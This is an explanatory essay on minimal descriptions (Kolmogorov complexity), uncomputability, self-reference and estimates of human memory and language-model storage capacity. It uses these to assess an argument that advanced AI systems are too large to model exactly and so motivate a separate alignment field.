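# Minimal descriptions larger than the modeller's mind, and the case for approximate models of behaviour

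## What does the argument say, and what is a minimal description?

Anyone who studies a system, whether a gas, an economy, a brain or a neural network, uses a description of it to predict what it will do. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics and computer science that took shape in the 1960s, provides a measure of the length of the shortest description that leaves nothing out. For some systems, even this description may be too long for any one person to hold in mind. One argument is that people can therefore model such systems only approximately, by their behaviour, and that advanced artificial intelligence is such a system and so needs its own research field, AI alignment.

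The one-line program "print '01' 500 times" prints a string of 1,000 alternating binary digits, 0101 and so on. Suppose instead that somebody produces the string by tossing a coin 1,000 times, writing 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A program can still print it by containing all the digits and an instruction to print them, but almost certainly no much shorter program can. There are far fewer short programs than strings of 1,000 digits, so fewer than one such string in 500,000 has a program 20 or more bits shorter than itself.

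The minimal description of an object x is the shortest program that prints x and then halts, in some programming language chosen beforehand. The length of that program in bits is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, usually written K(x). Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits the idea to Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin, who arrived at it independently in papers of 1964, 1965 and 1969.

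Most objects of interest lie somewhere between the alternating string and the coin flips. One of Grünwald's examples is a sequence of 10,000 digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s and no other order. A program can use the imbalance to compress the sequence to a fixed fraction of its length (about 72 per cent at those odds), but no further. The digits of π, another of his examples, look like coin flips to anyone who does not recognise them, yet a short program can generate as many as one likes. The only part of the program that grows is the number that specifies how many digits to produce. So an object can look very complicated and still have a tiny K. The definition also sets no limit on how long the program may run.

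### The choice of language, and why nobody can compute K

The value of K depends on the programming language, though only up to a point. Suppose somebody knows the shortest program for x in Python and wants a program for x in C. They can write a Python interpreter in C, once, and attach the Python program to it. The result is a C program that prints x, so

K_C(x) ≤ K_Python(x) + c,

where c is roughly the length of the interpreter. The same trick works in the other direction. The two measures therefore never differ by more than a constant, and the constant is the same for every x.

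The constant can outweigh everything else when the object is small, though it hardly matters when the object is very large. If the interpreter takes a million bits, the inequality is of no use for a string of 1,000 coin flips, and it is easy to devise a language in which a single command prints exactly that string. With small samples, the choice of the best description may therefore depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax, which Grünwald gives as one of two reasons why nobody can use the idealised theory directly on data.

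The constant matters because the argument compares the system's K with the modeller's capacity, n, the number of bits the modeller can devote to a model. The comparison is meaningful only if both numbers refer to the same language and differ by much more than the constant. A human modeller's "language" also includes whatever that person already knows, so a cardiologist can understand from one line of a patient's notes what a novice would need a chapter to follow. Conditional complexity, K(x|y), accounts for this prior knowledge by measuring the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y as input. For an expert, the relevant figure is often K(x|y), where y is the knowledge gained from years of training, and it may be far smaller than K(x).

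A harder limit is that no algorithm can compute K. The proof adapts the Berry paradox, which concerns "the smallest positive integer that nobody can define in fewer than twenty words", a phrase of thirteen words that seems to define it. Suppose a million-bit program could return K for any string. A loop could use it to check all strings in order of length and print the first one whose K is at least two million. The loop adds at most a few thousand bits, so the combined program is little more than a million bits long, yet it prints a string that no program under two million bits can print. This is a contradiction, so the million-bit program cannot exist. The same argument rules out a longer program if the two-million target is raised. Trying every short program in turn does not work either, because some never halt and no general test can identify them.

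A compressed file, together with the software that unpacks it, is a description of the original, so their combined size is an upper bound on K. It is not a lower bound, because a cleverer method might do better. Ordinary compression software cannot shorten the binary digits of π, for example, even though their K is tiny. Chaitin also proved that for any fixed, consistent set of axioms, there is a threshold such that the axioms cannot prove that any particular string has a K above it. So if a file of neural network weights does not compress well, that is weak evidence of a large K, not proof. To be confident of a lower bound, one has to know how the object arose. The 1,000 coin flips very probably have a K near 1,000 because they came from a coin.

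### Giving a physical system a complexity

A program can print a string of digits but not a gas or a brain. A gas or a brain therefore has no Kolmogorov complexity until someone decides which facts about it to write down and in how much detail.

The choice of what to specify can change the length of a description by more than twenty orders of magnitude. A litre of air at room temperature holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. Recording its exact state would require three coordinates of position and three of velocity for each molecule. Every additional binary digit of precision on those coordinates adds about 1.5 × 10²³ bits, so a record with unlimited precision would never end. An engineer who cares only about pressure, volume and temperature can describe the same litre of air in under 100 bits. Both descriptions are exact in the sense that matters here, because someone could recover from each,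 without error, everything it was meant to specify.

Precision also determines what takes up most of a description. Grünwald imagines a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the times it took to land, all recorded to a finite precision. A short description of the table gives the coefficients of Newton's law, then the heights, then the small deviations of the measured times from the predicted ones. With a more precise stopwatch, the deviations take more space to record but the law does not, and before long most of the description is measurement error. An object has endless properties, so a measure of its complexity has to be restricted to some of them. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), the economist Hayek set out to measure the complexity of the things a brain can classify, and counted only the properties by which someone means to classify them.

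A minimal description of a neural network could describe at least three things: the file of weights, the function from inputs to outputs, or a log of what the network did last week. Each has its own K, and the weights contain detail that makes no difference to the function. For example, in a simple network with a layer of 1,000 hidden units, reordering the units along with their connections leaves the outputs unchanged, but specifying one particular order takes about 8,500 bits.

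Redundancy of this sort lies behind a proposal to replace K altogether. The essay *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* objects that K looks only at the shortest program for a function, whereas a function with a great many programs ought to count as simple too. Its main example is physics. To simulate a universe, a programmer has to choose an origin and a set of axes, and those choices take up space in the program although every choice works equally well. The proposed measure adds up all the programs for the function, with less weight for the longer ones:

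−log₂ Σ 2^(−length of p), with the sum over every program p for the function.

Two programs of 17 bits then count as much as one of 16 bits, and 256 programs of equal length count as much as one program 8 bits shorter. The idea is attractive as an account of simplicity, but it does little to help a modeller with limited capacity. For finite strings, the two measures differ by at most a constant, a concession added to the essay later. If K far exceeds the modeller's capacity, the alternative measure does too.

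### The argument in five steps

In 2018, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI system is aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns the system's intent, not its competence, so an assistant that buys apples because it mistakenly believes its operator likes them is still aligned. Christiano granted that the definition is imprecise, partly because it is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system, which need not pursue the objective its developers trained it on. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a paper on how training data shapes AI systems, traces the underlying worry to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people who use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with had better be sure of the purpose they put into it.

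With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. A modeller with a capacity of n bits cannot hold an exact model longer than n bits.
2. Some systems have a Kolmogorov complexity greater than n.
3. The modeller must therefore model those systems approximately, by their behaviour.
4. Advanced AI systems are among them.
5. The work of making such systems pursue what people intend therefore needs a dedicated field, AI alignment.

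Step 1 is mathematical and little more than a restatement of the definition of capacity. Step 2 is also mathematical if the claim is only that such objects exist, since there are strings of any complexity. When applied to a particular system and a particular modeller, step 2 becomes an empirical claim, and given Chaitin's result, nobody should expect to settle it by proof.

Step 3 makes two claims. Steps 1 and 2 imply that the model must leave something out, but not that it must be a model of behaviour. A simplified wiring diagram is also an approximate model, and it describes parts and their connections rather than what the whole system does. Step 4 is an empirical claim, and whether it is true depends on which facts about an AI system the modeller wants to capture. Step 5 is a claim about how people should organise research. No theorem about program length can establish it without further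 premises about what existing disciplines already do and what a separate one would add.

There is also a gap between steps 3 and 5. The claim that no good approximation fits in the modeller's mind is much stronger than the claim that no exact model does. The engineer who describes a litre of air with three numbers has discarded practically all the information about the molecules and needs none of it. If some compact approximation predicted everything about an AI system that people care about, the lack of an exact model would matter little. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues roughly this. He expects that explanations of AI systems may never catch up with the systems' growing size, but finds this less troubling than it sounds because models and explanations can be useful even when they are incorrect.

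The five steps in this order are a reconstruction, and their parts have separate histories. The closest work to the whole argument is *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019). He reasons that every possible mind is finite but some have far more states than a human mind, so a human cannot fully understand them. He also treats explanation as a form of compression, useful only if it is shorter than the complete model. Some strings do not compress without loss, so certain decisions will have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. His example is a mortgage lender whose neural network weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. Listing all hundred with their weights is of no use to anyone. An explanation that names only the top two is readable but inaccurate, because the other 98 played a part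 and might have changed the outcome. Yampolskiy adds that a system could restrict itself to decisions with short explanations, but it would then make worse decisions.

This argument covers steps 1 and 2 and much of steps 3 and 4, but Yampolskiy does not go on to argue for a separate field. The argument has two weak points. First, the number of states is a poor guide to the length of a description. A counter with 1,000 binary digits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, but a one-line program describes it completely. Second, the existence of incompressible strings does not show that any actual network is incompressible, because training is very different from drawing a string at random.

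Hayek had reached a similar limit from psychology. He held that any apparatus that classifies objects must be more complex than the objects it classifies, so no brain can fully explain a brain. For example, each rod has a single length, but a machine that sorts rods by length must be able to respond differently to many lengths. The brain can still reach what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, just as a physicist can know exactly how waves form and travel but be unable to predict the shape of the next one at a given spot. His requirement is stricter than step 1 because it applies to an apparatus that must handle every object in a class, whereas storing a description of one particular rod takes no more room than the description itself. Hayek also allowed that people who know only the principle might build a machine that predicts what a brain will do. The exact model would then be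 outside the modeller's head, but it would be no smaller.

John von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* makes the move from complexity to a new discipline. Von Neumann considered what it would take to define visual analogy, the ability to see that a neat triangle, a curved one and a half-drawn one are all triangles. He doubted that anyone could write the definition in a practical amount of space, and suggested that the wiring of the visual brain might be the simplest description of this ability. He called for a new, essentially logical theory of highly complicated automata to deal with objects of this kind. This partly resembles step 5, but von Neumann wanted the theory to understand and build such machines, and he expected logic to become more like neurology in the process. He thus proposed to deal with excessive complexity by studying the mechanism more closely,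 whereas step 3 turns to behaviour.

*You Are What You Eat* also calls for a mathematical science of alignment, but its argument has no premise about size. It argues that standard tests cannot give adequate assurance that AI systems are safe, because the systems can generalise in different ways. The same problem could arise in a network small enough for one person to memorise. The paper proposes studying how patterns in the training data produce structure inside the system, and how that structure governs the system's behaviour on new inputs.

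## Must a modeller leave something out when the description exceeds its capacity?

Step 1 of the argument is that a modeller with a capacity of n bits cannot hold an exact model longer than n bits. A simple count shows that even a clever notation can pack long descriptions into a few symbols for at most a tiny share of objects, so it rarely gets round this limit.

There are two descriptions of one bit (0 and 1), four of two bits, eight of three bits, and so on. Including the empty description, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 descriptions of at most n bits. Two different objects cannot share an exact description, because nobody could tell which of them it described. So descriptions of at most n bits can exactly describe fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ objects.

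There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 binary digits, but fewer than 2⁸⁰¹ descriptions of 800 bits or less, so fewer than one string in 2¹⁹⁹ (about 8 × 10⁵⁹) can have a description that short. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (Shen, 2015) applies the same count to a company that claims its software shrinks every sufficiently long file to 90 per cent of its size or less. The claim must be false, because there are fewer short files than long ones. A notation can give one object a shorter description only by taking that description away from another.

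The proof relies on only one assumption about how the modeller turns a description back into an object, namely that the same description always yields the same object. The decoder could be a Python interpreter, a human brain or some device that no computer could imitate, so Step 1 does not depend on the view that the mind is a kind of computer.

The limit applies only when the modeller must recover the whole object exactly. Someone who has tossed a coin 1,000 times can store the result of the first toss in one bit and the total number of heads in ten. They can also say that there were between 400 and 600 heads without storing anything about the tosses, and they will be wrong less than once in a billion times. The limit returns when the answers to a set of questions together determine the whole string. For example, 800 bits are almost never enough to say correctly whether each of the 1,000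 tosses came up heads. The modeller has to leave something out, but, as with the litre of air, it may not need what it leaves out.

### What the modeller already knows

Suppose two people have copies of the same file of a million random binary digits, and one of them changes 100 digits. Describing the new file from scratch would take about a million bits. But the other person already has the old file, so they only need a list of the 100 changed positions, which takes 2,000 bits at 20 bits each. Shen introduces conditional complexity with a similar case, a message to a friend who already knows a string similar to the one being sent. If y is everything the modeller already has, K(x|y) is the length of the shortest description of x given y, and this description must fit into the modeller's spare capacity.

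Prior knowledge takes up room too, however. Shen proves that

K(x, y) = K(y) + K(x|y),

apart from small terms that grow only with the logarithms of the complexities. Here K(x, y) is the length of the shortest program that produces both strings. Anyone who has such a program can get x from it, so K(x) cannot be much larger than K(y) + K(x|y). Knowledge with a complexity of a million bits can therefore shorten the description of a system by about a million bits at most. It will shorten most descriptions by almost nothing, because the counting proof applies just as well to programs that receive y as input. The saving is large only when the system and the knowledge have a lot in common.

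One person's brain has a lot in common with another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a chess player who tries to predict her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's presumed beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making to choose a move, and expects the opponent to choose the same one. On this account, known as simulation theory, she doesn't need a store of general facts about what makes people tick, because "we just do the ticking for them". She only has to add how the opponent differs from her, such as a weaker grasp of endgames or a threat the opponent has not noticed.

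The saving is easier to see in an example from an older edition of the encyclopedia's entry, about a person who loses a credit card. Predicting from general principles that this person will act requires a rule that connects a belief about what will otherwise happen, a desire to prevent it and the absence of any worse side effect. Someone who asks "What would I do?" doesn't have to state the rule, because their own reasoning already follows it.

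Psychologists disagree about how much of everyday prediction works like this. *Two Mechanisms for Simulating Other Minds* links the method to particular brain regions and calls it self-projection. But MIT neuroscientists who studied blind people, as MIT News reports in *Thinking of you*, concluded that people instead have an abstract model of how minds work, which they can apply even to experiences they have never had. The dispute matters little for the length of the description, because the chess player has y before the game starts, whether y is her own reasoning or a theory of minds that she has learned.

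Neither method gives her an exact model of her opponent. Two brains differ in a vast number of connections, and a full list of the differences might be far too long for her to hold. Their likeness gives her an approximation that takes little effort, but it becomes less reliable as the likeness weakens. In *Sympathetic Minds*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people who studied brains from scratch, as they study gravity or cars, would not come up with good hypotheses within their lifetimes. He says people can understand each other because each has a similar brain to use as the hypothesis. He does not expect this to work for an artificial mind built on a different plan, which might have nothing that corresponds to happiness or sympathy. For a system like that, K(x|y) could be almost as large as K(x), even for a modeller who understands people very well.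 A neural network trained on human writing may fall somewhere between a human brain and such a system.

### Can a mind contain a description of itself?

The closest possible likeness is between a modeller and itself. It is tempting to think that no mind could contain a complete description of itself. The description would have to fit inside the mind and leave room for everything else, and it would also have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The following line is a counterexample:

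Write out the next phrase, then write it out again in quotation marks: "Write out the next phrase, then write it out again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up with a copy of the whole line. There is no endless regress because the phrase in quotation marks is copied twice, first to reproduce the instruction and then to reproduce the quotation. Computer scientists call a program that prints its own text a quine. One in Python is 31 characters long: `s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)`.

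*Embodied observations from an intrinsic perspective can entail quantum dynamics* (2020) names the two parts of the general recipe Alice and Bob. Alice prints the text of Bob. Bob takes any text it receives, computes a program that prints it, and outputs that program followed by the text. When the text is Bob's own, the program that prints it is Alice, so Bob outputs Alice followed by Bob, which is the complete program. Neither part has to contain itself, because Bob can reconstruct Alice from what Alice printed.

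Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938, his second recursion theorem. For any computable procedure f that turns the text of one program into the text of another, there is a program e that behaves exactly like f(e). *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the quine by letting f(x) be the program that prints x, so that e prints its own text. If f(x) is instead a procedure for building a machine from the description x, the theorem yields the self-reproducing automaton that von Neumann designed. More generally, as *Kolmogorov Complexity Theory over the Reals* (2008) explains, a program can perform any computable operation on its own text without receiving that text as input, such as counting its characters or simulating itself one step at a time.

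So size alone does not prevent a mind from containing a description of itself. Whether it can depends on how much of its contents it could reconstruct from the rest. The two halves of the English quine are almost the same phrase, so a description of one half nearly gives the other. But if a memory of N bits is filled with the results of coin tosses, then by the counting proof its contents almost certainly have no description much shorter than N bits, so a complete description would not fit in any much smaller part of the memory. A human brain presumably lies somewhere between these extremes. Self-printing programs also don't refute Hayek's conclusion that no brain can fully explain a brain, since printing one text does not come close to classifying every object of a kind.

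### Evidence that a system is too large, without proof

To apply step 1 to a particular system, a modeller needs some reason to believe that the system's K exceeds n. In *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems*, Chaitin (1974) set out to measure how hard theorems are to prove by the number of bits in the axioms. The threshold L comes from his incompleteness theorem, which applies to any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic. Nobody can use such axioms to prove that the K of any particular string exceeds L. *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) adds that a program can work out a suitable L from the axioms, but that there is no general method for using such an L to find a string whose K exceeds it.

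The proof again borrows from the Berry paradox. It uses a program that goes through every possible proof in order, stops at the first one showing that some string has a K greater than L, and prints that string. The part that generates and checks proofs has the same length whatever L is. Suppose this part takes 30,000 bits and L is one million, which takes 20 bits to write. The whole program is then 30,020 bits long. If a proof existed that some string has a K above one million, the program would find such a proof and print its string, which would then have a K of at most 30,020. The axioms could also prove this, because the program's run is a finite calculation, so they would be inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, there is no such proof and the program searches forever.

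Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues (2013), in *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity*, point to a second proof, which uses the self-reference that Kleene's theorem allows. In simplified form, a program p searches for a proof that p itself does not print some particular string. If p finds such a proof, it prints that string, contradicting the proof. Consistent axioms therefore cannot prove, for any string, that p does not print it. They also cannot prove that any particular string has a K greater than the length of p, because this would imply that p does not print that string.

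The limit L is surprisingly low. Baez (2016), in *Surprises in Logic*, reports Chaitin's result that, for one version of the programming language LISP, L is at most N + 2,359 if the axioms fit into a program of N bits. An experienced programmer whom Baez asked about other reasonable languages and axioms guessed a few kilobytes. Shen roughly estimates that L does not exceed 100,000 for most natural choices. Baez also points out that strange choices of language and axioms can make L arbitrarily large or small, so it is not a measure of human reason. Chaitin took the complexity of a set of axioms as a measure of their power. The theorem does not depend on this interpretation, which has drawn considerable criticism that *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) traces to van Lambalgen, Fallis and Raatikainen.

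If a modeller's capacity is larger than L, as a person's almost certainly is, then nobody can prove from those axioms that any specific system has a K greater than n. We can still prove from them that infinitely many such objects exist, because the counting proof uses only arithmetic.

Mathematicians can still be practically certain that a string has a high K when they cannot prove it. Shen imagines someone recording a million coin tosses. The chance that the resulting string has a K of 100,000 or less is below one in 2⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, yet it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of arithmetic or set theory that its K is higher. Bienvenu and colleagues asked whether mathematicians could adopt such statements as new axioms. They would toss a coin n times and then assume that the string has a K of at least n − 1,000, which is false with a probability below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The method is safe but not very useful,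 because if a statement chosen in advance has no proof from the ordinary axioms, the chance of proving it this way is no greater than the risk of error they accepted.

The evidence is weaker for a brain, an economy or a neural network, because coin tosses didn't produce them. A modeller can search systematically for short descriptions using a method Shen gives, which is to run every program up to some length for a fixed number of steps and note the shortest one that prints the right string. As the number of steps increases, the length of that program never rises, and it eventually reaches K. But the modeller can't tell when it has reached K, so one who has searched for years without finding a short description may have stopped too early.

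Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* gives the Mandelbrot set as another example, like the digits of π, of an intricate object with a short description. This mathematical figure reveals new detail at every magnification, yet it comes from a very simple rule. Baez's example is an animated video of an alien planet, which a program of less than 4 kilobytes generated on a Windows XP computer in 2009. The program also relied on the operating system and graphics drivers, so 4 kilobytes is an upper bound on K(x|y), where x is the video and y is the rest of the computer. The programmer whom Baez consulted thought that this other software, if rewritten as compactly as possible, would add less than most people expect. A subculture of programmers who compete to produce impressive displays from tiny files took decades to develop the tricks behind such programs. Someone who had only the video and knew none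 of those tricks would have had good reason to think that it needed a long description.

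## How much can a human mind hold, and how large are the systems it studies?

Step 2 of the argument claims that some systems have a K greater than n. Testing this on a real case requires figures for both the modeller and the system. Estimates of human memory range from about ten million bits to several hundred trillion, largely because researchers have measured different things.

In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) estimated how much information a normal adult retains. He used the rates at which people add information to very long-term memory and lose it, and the amount they must have stored to perform as they do on memory tests. In one calculation, he assumed that people store a random code for each picture they see and recognise a picture when its code matches a stored one. Short codes would cause many false matches. For example, there are only 16,384 codes of 14 bits, so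 someone who had stored 2,500 of them would mistake about one new picture in seven for an old one. From people's actual accuracy, he calculated that they store 10 to 14 bits per picture.

All of Landauer's methods gave totals of around 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes. Over 70 years, that is less than half a bit per second. The estimate from recognition tests counts only the information needed to pass the test, so it could miss details that people remember but were not tested on. *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (Hunter, 1988) responds to Landauer's estimate.

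Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated only what an English-speaking adult knows about the language. They compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning to find how many bits it takes to pick out English from a range of plausible alternatives. Their best guess is 12.5 million bits, of which 12 million are for the meanings of about 40,000 words and idioms. They treated each meaning as a small region in a space of 300 dimensions. Distances between nouns in WordNet, a database of related words, suggested that a learner needs about one bit per dimension. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, their frequencies 80,000, and syntax about 700.

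The treatment of meaning is the weakest part of the estimate, and the total could be anywhere from 0.8 to 40.8 million bits. The low end assumes that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with each, which takes about 554,000 bits. The method resembles K(x|y) because it counts only what learners add to what they already have. It also gives some idea of how much time and information it takes to learn a detailed model. A language is a complicated system, and nearly everyone learns to model one well, over about 18 years at nearly 2,000 bits a day.

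Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used the sizes of synapses (connections between neurons) to estimate how much information each can store. They reconstructed a block of rat hippocampus, about 6 micrometres across, from electron microscope images. In a few places, one nerve fibre formed two synapses on the same branch of the same receiving neuron. Both synapses had experienced the same signals, so any difference in size would show how imprecisely the brain adjusts them. The two were nearly the same size, typically varying by about 8 per cent. Synapses in the sample ranged in size by a factor of 60. Given the 8 per cent variation, that range contains about 26 distinguishable sizes if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69 per cent of the time. Size closely tracks strength, so a synapse can store log₂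 26, or about 4.7 bits.

That figure comes from 17 pairs of synapses in three rats. Applying it to a whole human brain is a large extrapolation, but if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the total is 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes the result of nearly the same multiplication as an upper bound on the brain's capacity. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses and warns that the brain is highly redundant, so some synapses may not contribute to memory.

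How fast a person can take in a model is a separate matter from how much they can hold. Zheng and Meister's survey *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* puts the throughput of human behaviour at about 10 bits per second, averaged over activities such as speaking, reading, typing, memorising digits and solving Rubik's cube. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this is the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a task. In typing, the choice of key counts because it changes the text, but the force of the keypress does not. English is predictable enough that each letter carries only about one bit, so a very fast typist typing ten characters a second reaches about 10 bits per second.

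The senses take in far more, around 10⁹ bits per second, and other researchers give different limits. *The restless brain* puts conscious awareness at 100 bits per second or less. At 10 bits per second for 16 hours a day, a person would process only about 1.5 × 10¹⁰ bits in 70 years. Someone who learned at that rate and forgot nothing would store about 15 times Landauer's figure, still far below the estimate from synapses.

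### How much a neural network can store

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how many bits of data each parameter can hold. A model can predict a good deal of ordinary text from general patterns without memorising it, so they trained models on random sequences, which have no patterns. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each chosen at random from 2,048 possibilities, so each token contained 11 bits and each sequence contained 704 bits.

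A model gives every possible next token a probability, and a standard compression method turns these probabilities into a code. A token with a probability of one half takes one bit. If a trained model gave every token in a 64-token sequence that probability, anyone with the model could write the sequence in 64 bits instead of 704, and the 640 bits saved would count as memorised. Morris and colleagues added up these savings over all the sequences and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose to a plateau, which they took as the model's capacity. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

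The team's overall estimate is 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no data. The models in these experiments had between about 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The team used its largest models, which had up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test predictions about whether an outsider can tell which texts a model trained on.

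Allen-Zhu and Li, in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), used invented facts instead of random sequences and arrived at 2 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter.

Mistral Large 4, a language model from October 2026, has about 1.05 trillion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, it could store roughly 3.8 × 10¹² bits, though this extrapolates to a network some 50,000 times larger than any Morris and colleagues measured. At 2 bits per parameter, the total would be 2.1 × 10¹² bits. It could be lower still, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity falls to 0.7 bits per parameter when each parameter is rounded to 4 bits, and falls by a factor of 1.3 in networks that divide into 32 "experts" and use only a few at a time.

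The result measures storage, not K. If a network has memorised as much random data as it can, the K of its weights must be at least about as large as the amount it memorised, because anyone with the weights could shorten the description of the data by that much. But Mistral Large 4 learned from text, and a modeller who already has the training data might be able to describe its weights much more briefly, for example with the program that trained it. At 16 bits per parameter, the file of weights gives an upper bound on K of about 1.7 × 10¹³ bits.

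The human figures are counts of the bits needed to single out what someone knows, or the states of a synapse, from a set of alternatives, so they aren't values of K either. For data from a known random source, such a count is close to K on average, as Morris and colleagues note. If the data have an unnoticed pattern, the count can be much higher than K.

| What the estimate covers | Bits | Compared with Mistral Large 4 |
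|---|---|---|
| An adult's knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10⁷ | 300,000 times smaller |
| Everything an adult retains (Landauer) | 10⁹ | 3,800 times smaller |
| Data that Mistral Large 4 could store (extrapolation) | 3.8 × 10¹² | – |
| 10¹⁴ synapses at 4.7 bits each (extrapolation from Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ | 120 times larger |

So the network is thousands of times too big for a human mind on one estimate of the mind's capacity, but would fit more than a hundred times over on another. Better figures for the network would not settle whether it fits. Even the full file of weights is smaller than 4.7 × 10¹³ bits, the capacity implied by the lowest synapse count.

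Other systems are much larger. Nowinski's *On human nanoscale synaptome* (2024) sets out three ways to describe the synapses of a human brain. The simplest description lists which neurons each synapse joins and at which of their terminals, and the others add positions and sizes. Naming only the two neurons at a synapse takes 74 bits, because the brain has about 86 billion neurons. For 10¹⁴ synapses, that is about 7 × 10¹⁵ bits, 16 times as many as their strengths require. This is again only an upper bound on K, since the wiring follows rules that a shorter description could use.

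The litre of air is a clearer case for step 2. Its molecules have collided so often that their exact positions are about as patternless as coin tosses, so almost certainly no short description can replace the full record. That record is far larger than any estimate of human memory. For a neural network, however, the comparison depends on how capacity is defined.

### Which capacity does the argument need?

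In the argument, n is the number of bits the modeller can *devote* to a model. Nobody can clear out all their synapses and fill them with the weights of a network, because they need many of those synapses to see, walk and talk.

Retrieval is another obstacle. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that counting the possible states of a synapse gives an upper bound, which an ideal observer could reach by inspecting the synapses directly. A brain has to recover what it stored from the firing of its neurons. The paper also counts the places where a new synapse could grow, which might store information that the figure of 4.7 bits per synapse leaves out. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than they need for storage. If he is right, filling the spare capacity with data might make that data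 much harder to use.

Landauer's own figure is closer to the relevant quantity but still too high, because it includes everything an adult remembers, such as faces and song lyrics. Spread over a lifetime's waking hours, it comes to about 0.7 bits per second. At that rate, a specialist who studied one system for eight hours a day for ten years would retain about 7 × 10⁷ bits. This calculation is crude, but its result is within a factor of six of the estimate for a language, which people also spend many years learning. If n for a single system is in the tens of millions of bits, then Mistral Large 4 could store tens of thousands of times more than a specialist could devote to that system.

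The specialist also could not think about all of those bits at once. *Artificial Stupidity* cites the psychologist George Miller's result that people can keep only seven items, give or take two, in working memory. People therefore have to work through a large model a few pieces at a time.

### Notebooks, teams and computers

Step 1 applies to any modeller, including a group with computers, but such a group has a far larger n. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of Mistral Large 4 take about 2.1 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard disk. Anyone with that disk has an exact description of the network and can copy it without error. In this sense, the limit on human memory does not apply to a laboratory.

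The limit on how fast people can take in information applies again when the people in the laboratory want to know what is on the disk. At 10 bits per second, one person would need about 12,000 years without sleep to read 3.8 × 10¹² bits. A thousand people could split the reading and finish in 12 years, but each would then know only a thousandth of the contents and could explain it to the others no faster than they could have read it themselves. A direct connection to the brain might not help much. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* recounts Zheng and Meister's half-joking suggestion that a person typing through a Neuralink brain implant with a very large number of channels may communicate at about the speed of a phone call.

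Teams do much better when nobody needs the whole description. An airliner has far more parts than any engineer can remember, but the people who design the landing gear need to know only a few facts about the engines. This works because the parts of an aircraft affect each other in limited and mostly predictable ways. Interpretability researchers study whether anyone can divide a large neural network into such parts.

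### Can a theory have a billion parameters?

People may not need to hold the model in their own minds. In the essay *Billion-Parameter Theories* (2026), Sean Linehan argues that scientists have wrongly assumed that good theories are small. A theory of a particular economy or climate may need billions of parameters, and machines can now hold theories of that size. He expects the trained weights for each system will always be vast, but he thinks the architecture that learns them might be compact and universal, and could be a good explanation in the physicist David Deutsch's sense.

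This is a reasonable answer to the claim that a model must fit inside someone's head to be useful, but it is less convincing as a claim about how large theories have to be. If a network with a billion parameters predicts an economy well, a billion parameters are enough, but a smaller model might do just as well. Morris and colleagues mention that language models can keep much of their usefulness when engineers reduce them to fewer than 2 bits per parameter. And a compact architecture doesn't help a person understand a particular economy if everything specific to that economy is in the weights.

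*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) describes emergence as the appearance of higher-level properties that let people replace a high-dimensional mechanism with a theory with fewer variables. It associates intelligence with the idea that "less is more". By that standard, a laboratory with an accurate billion-parameter model of an economy has a very good instrument, but it still has to find the few variables that would let someone understand the economy.

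How much people lose by insisting on small models depends on what they want the models for. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) distinguish understanding a model from using it to understand the world. In one of their examples, a model of LEGO prices can show sets with a higher minimum age as more expensive, cheaper or no different, depending on which other facts it includes, such as the number and weight of the pieces. A model with only age and price is easy to follow, but it may mislead people about how the two are related.

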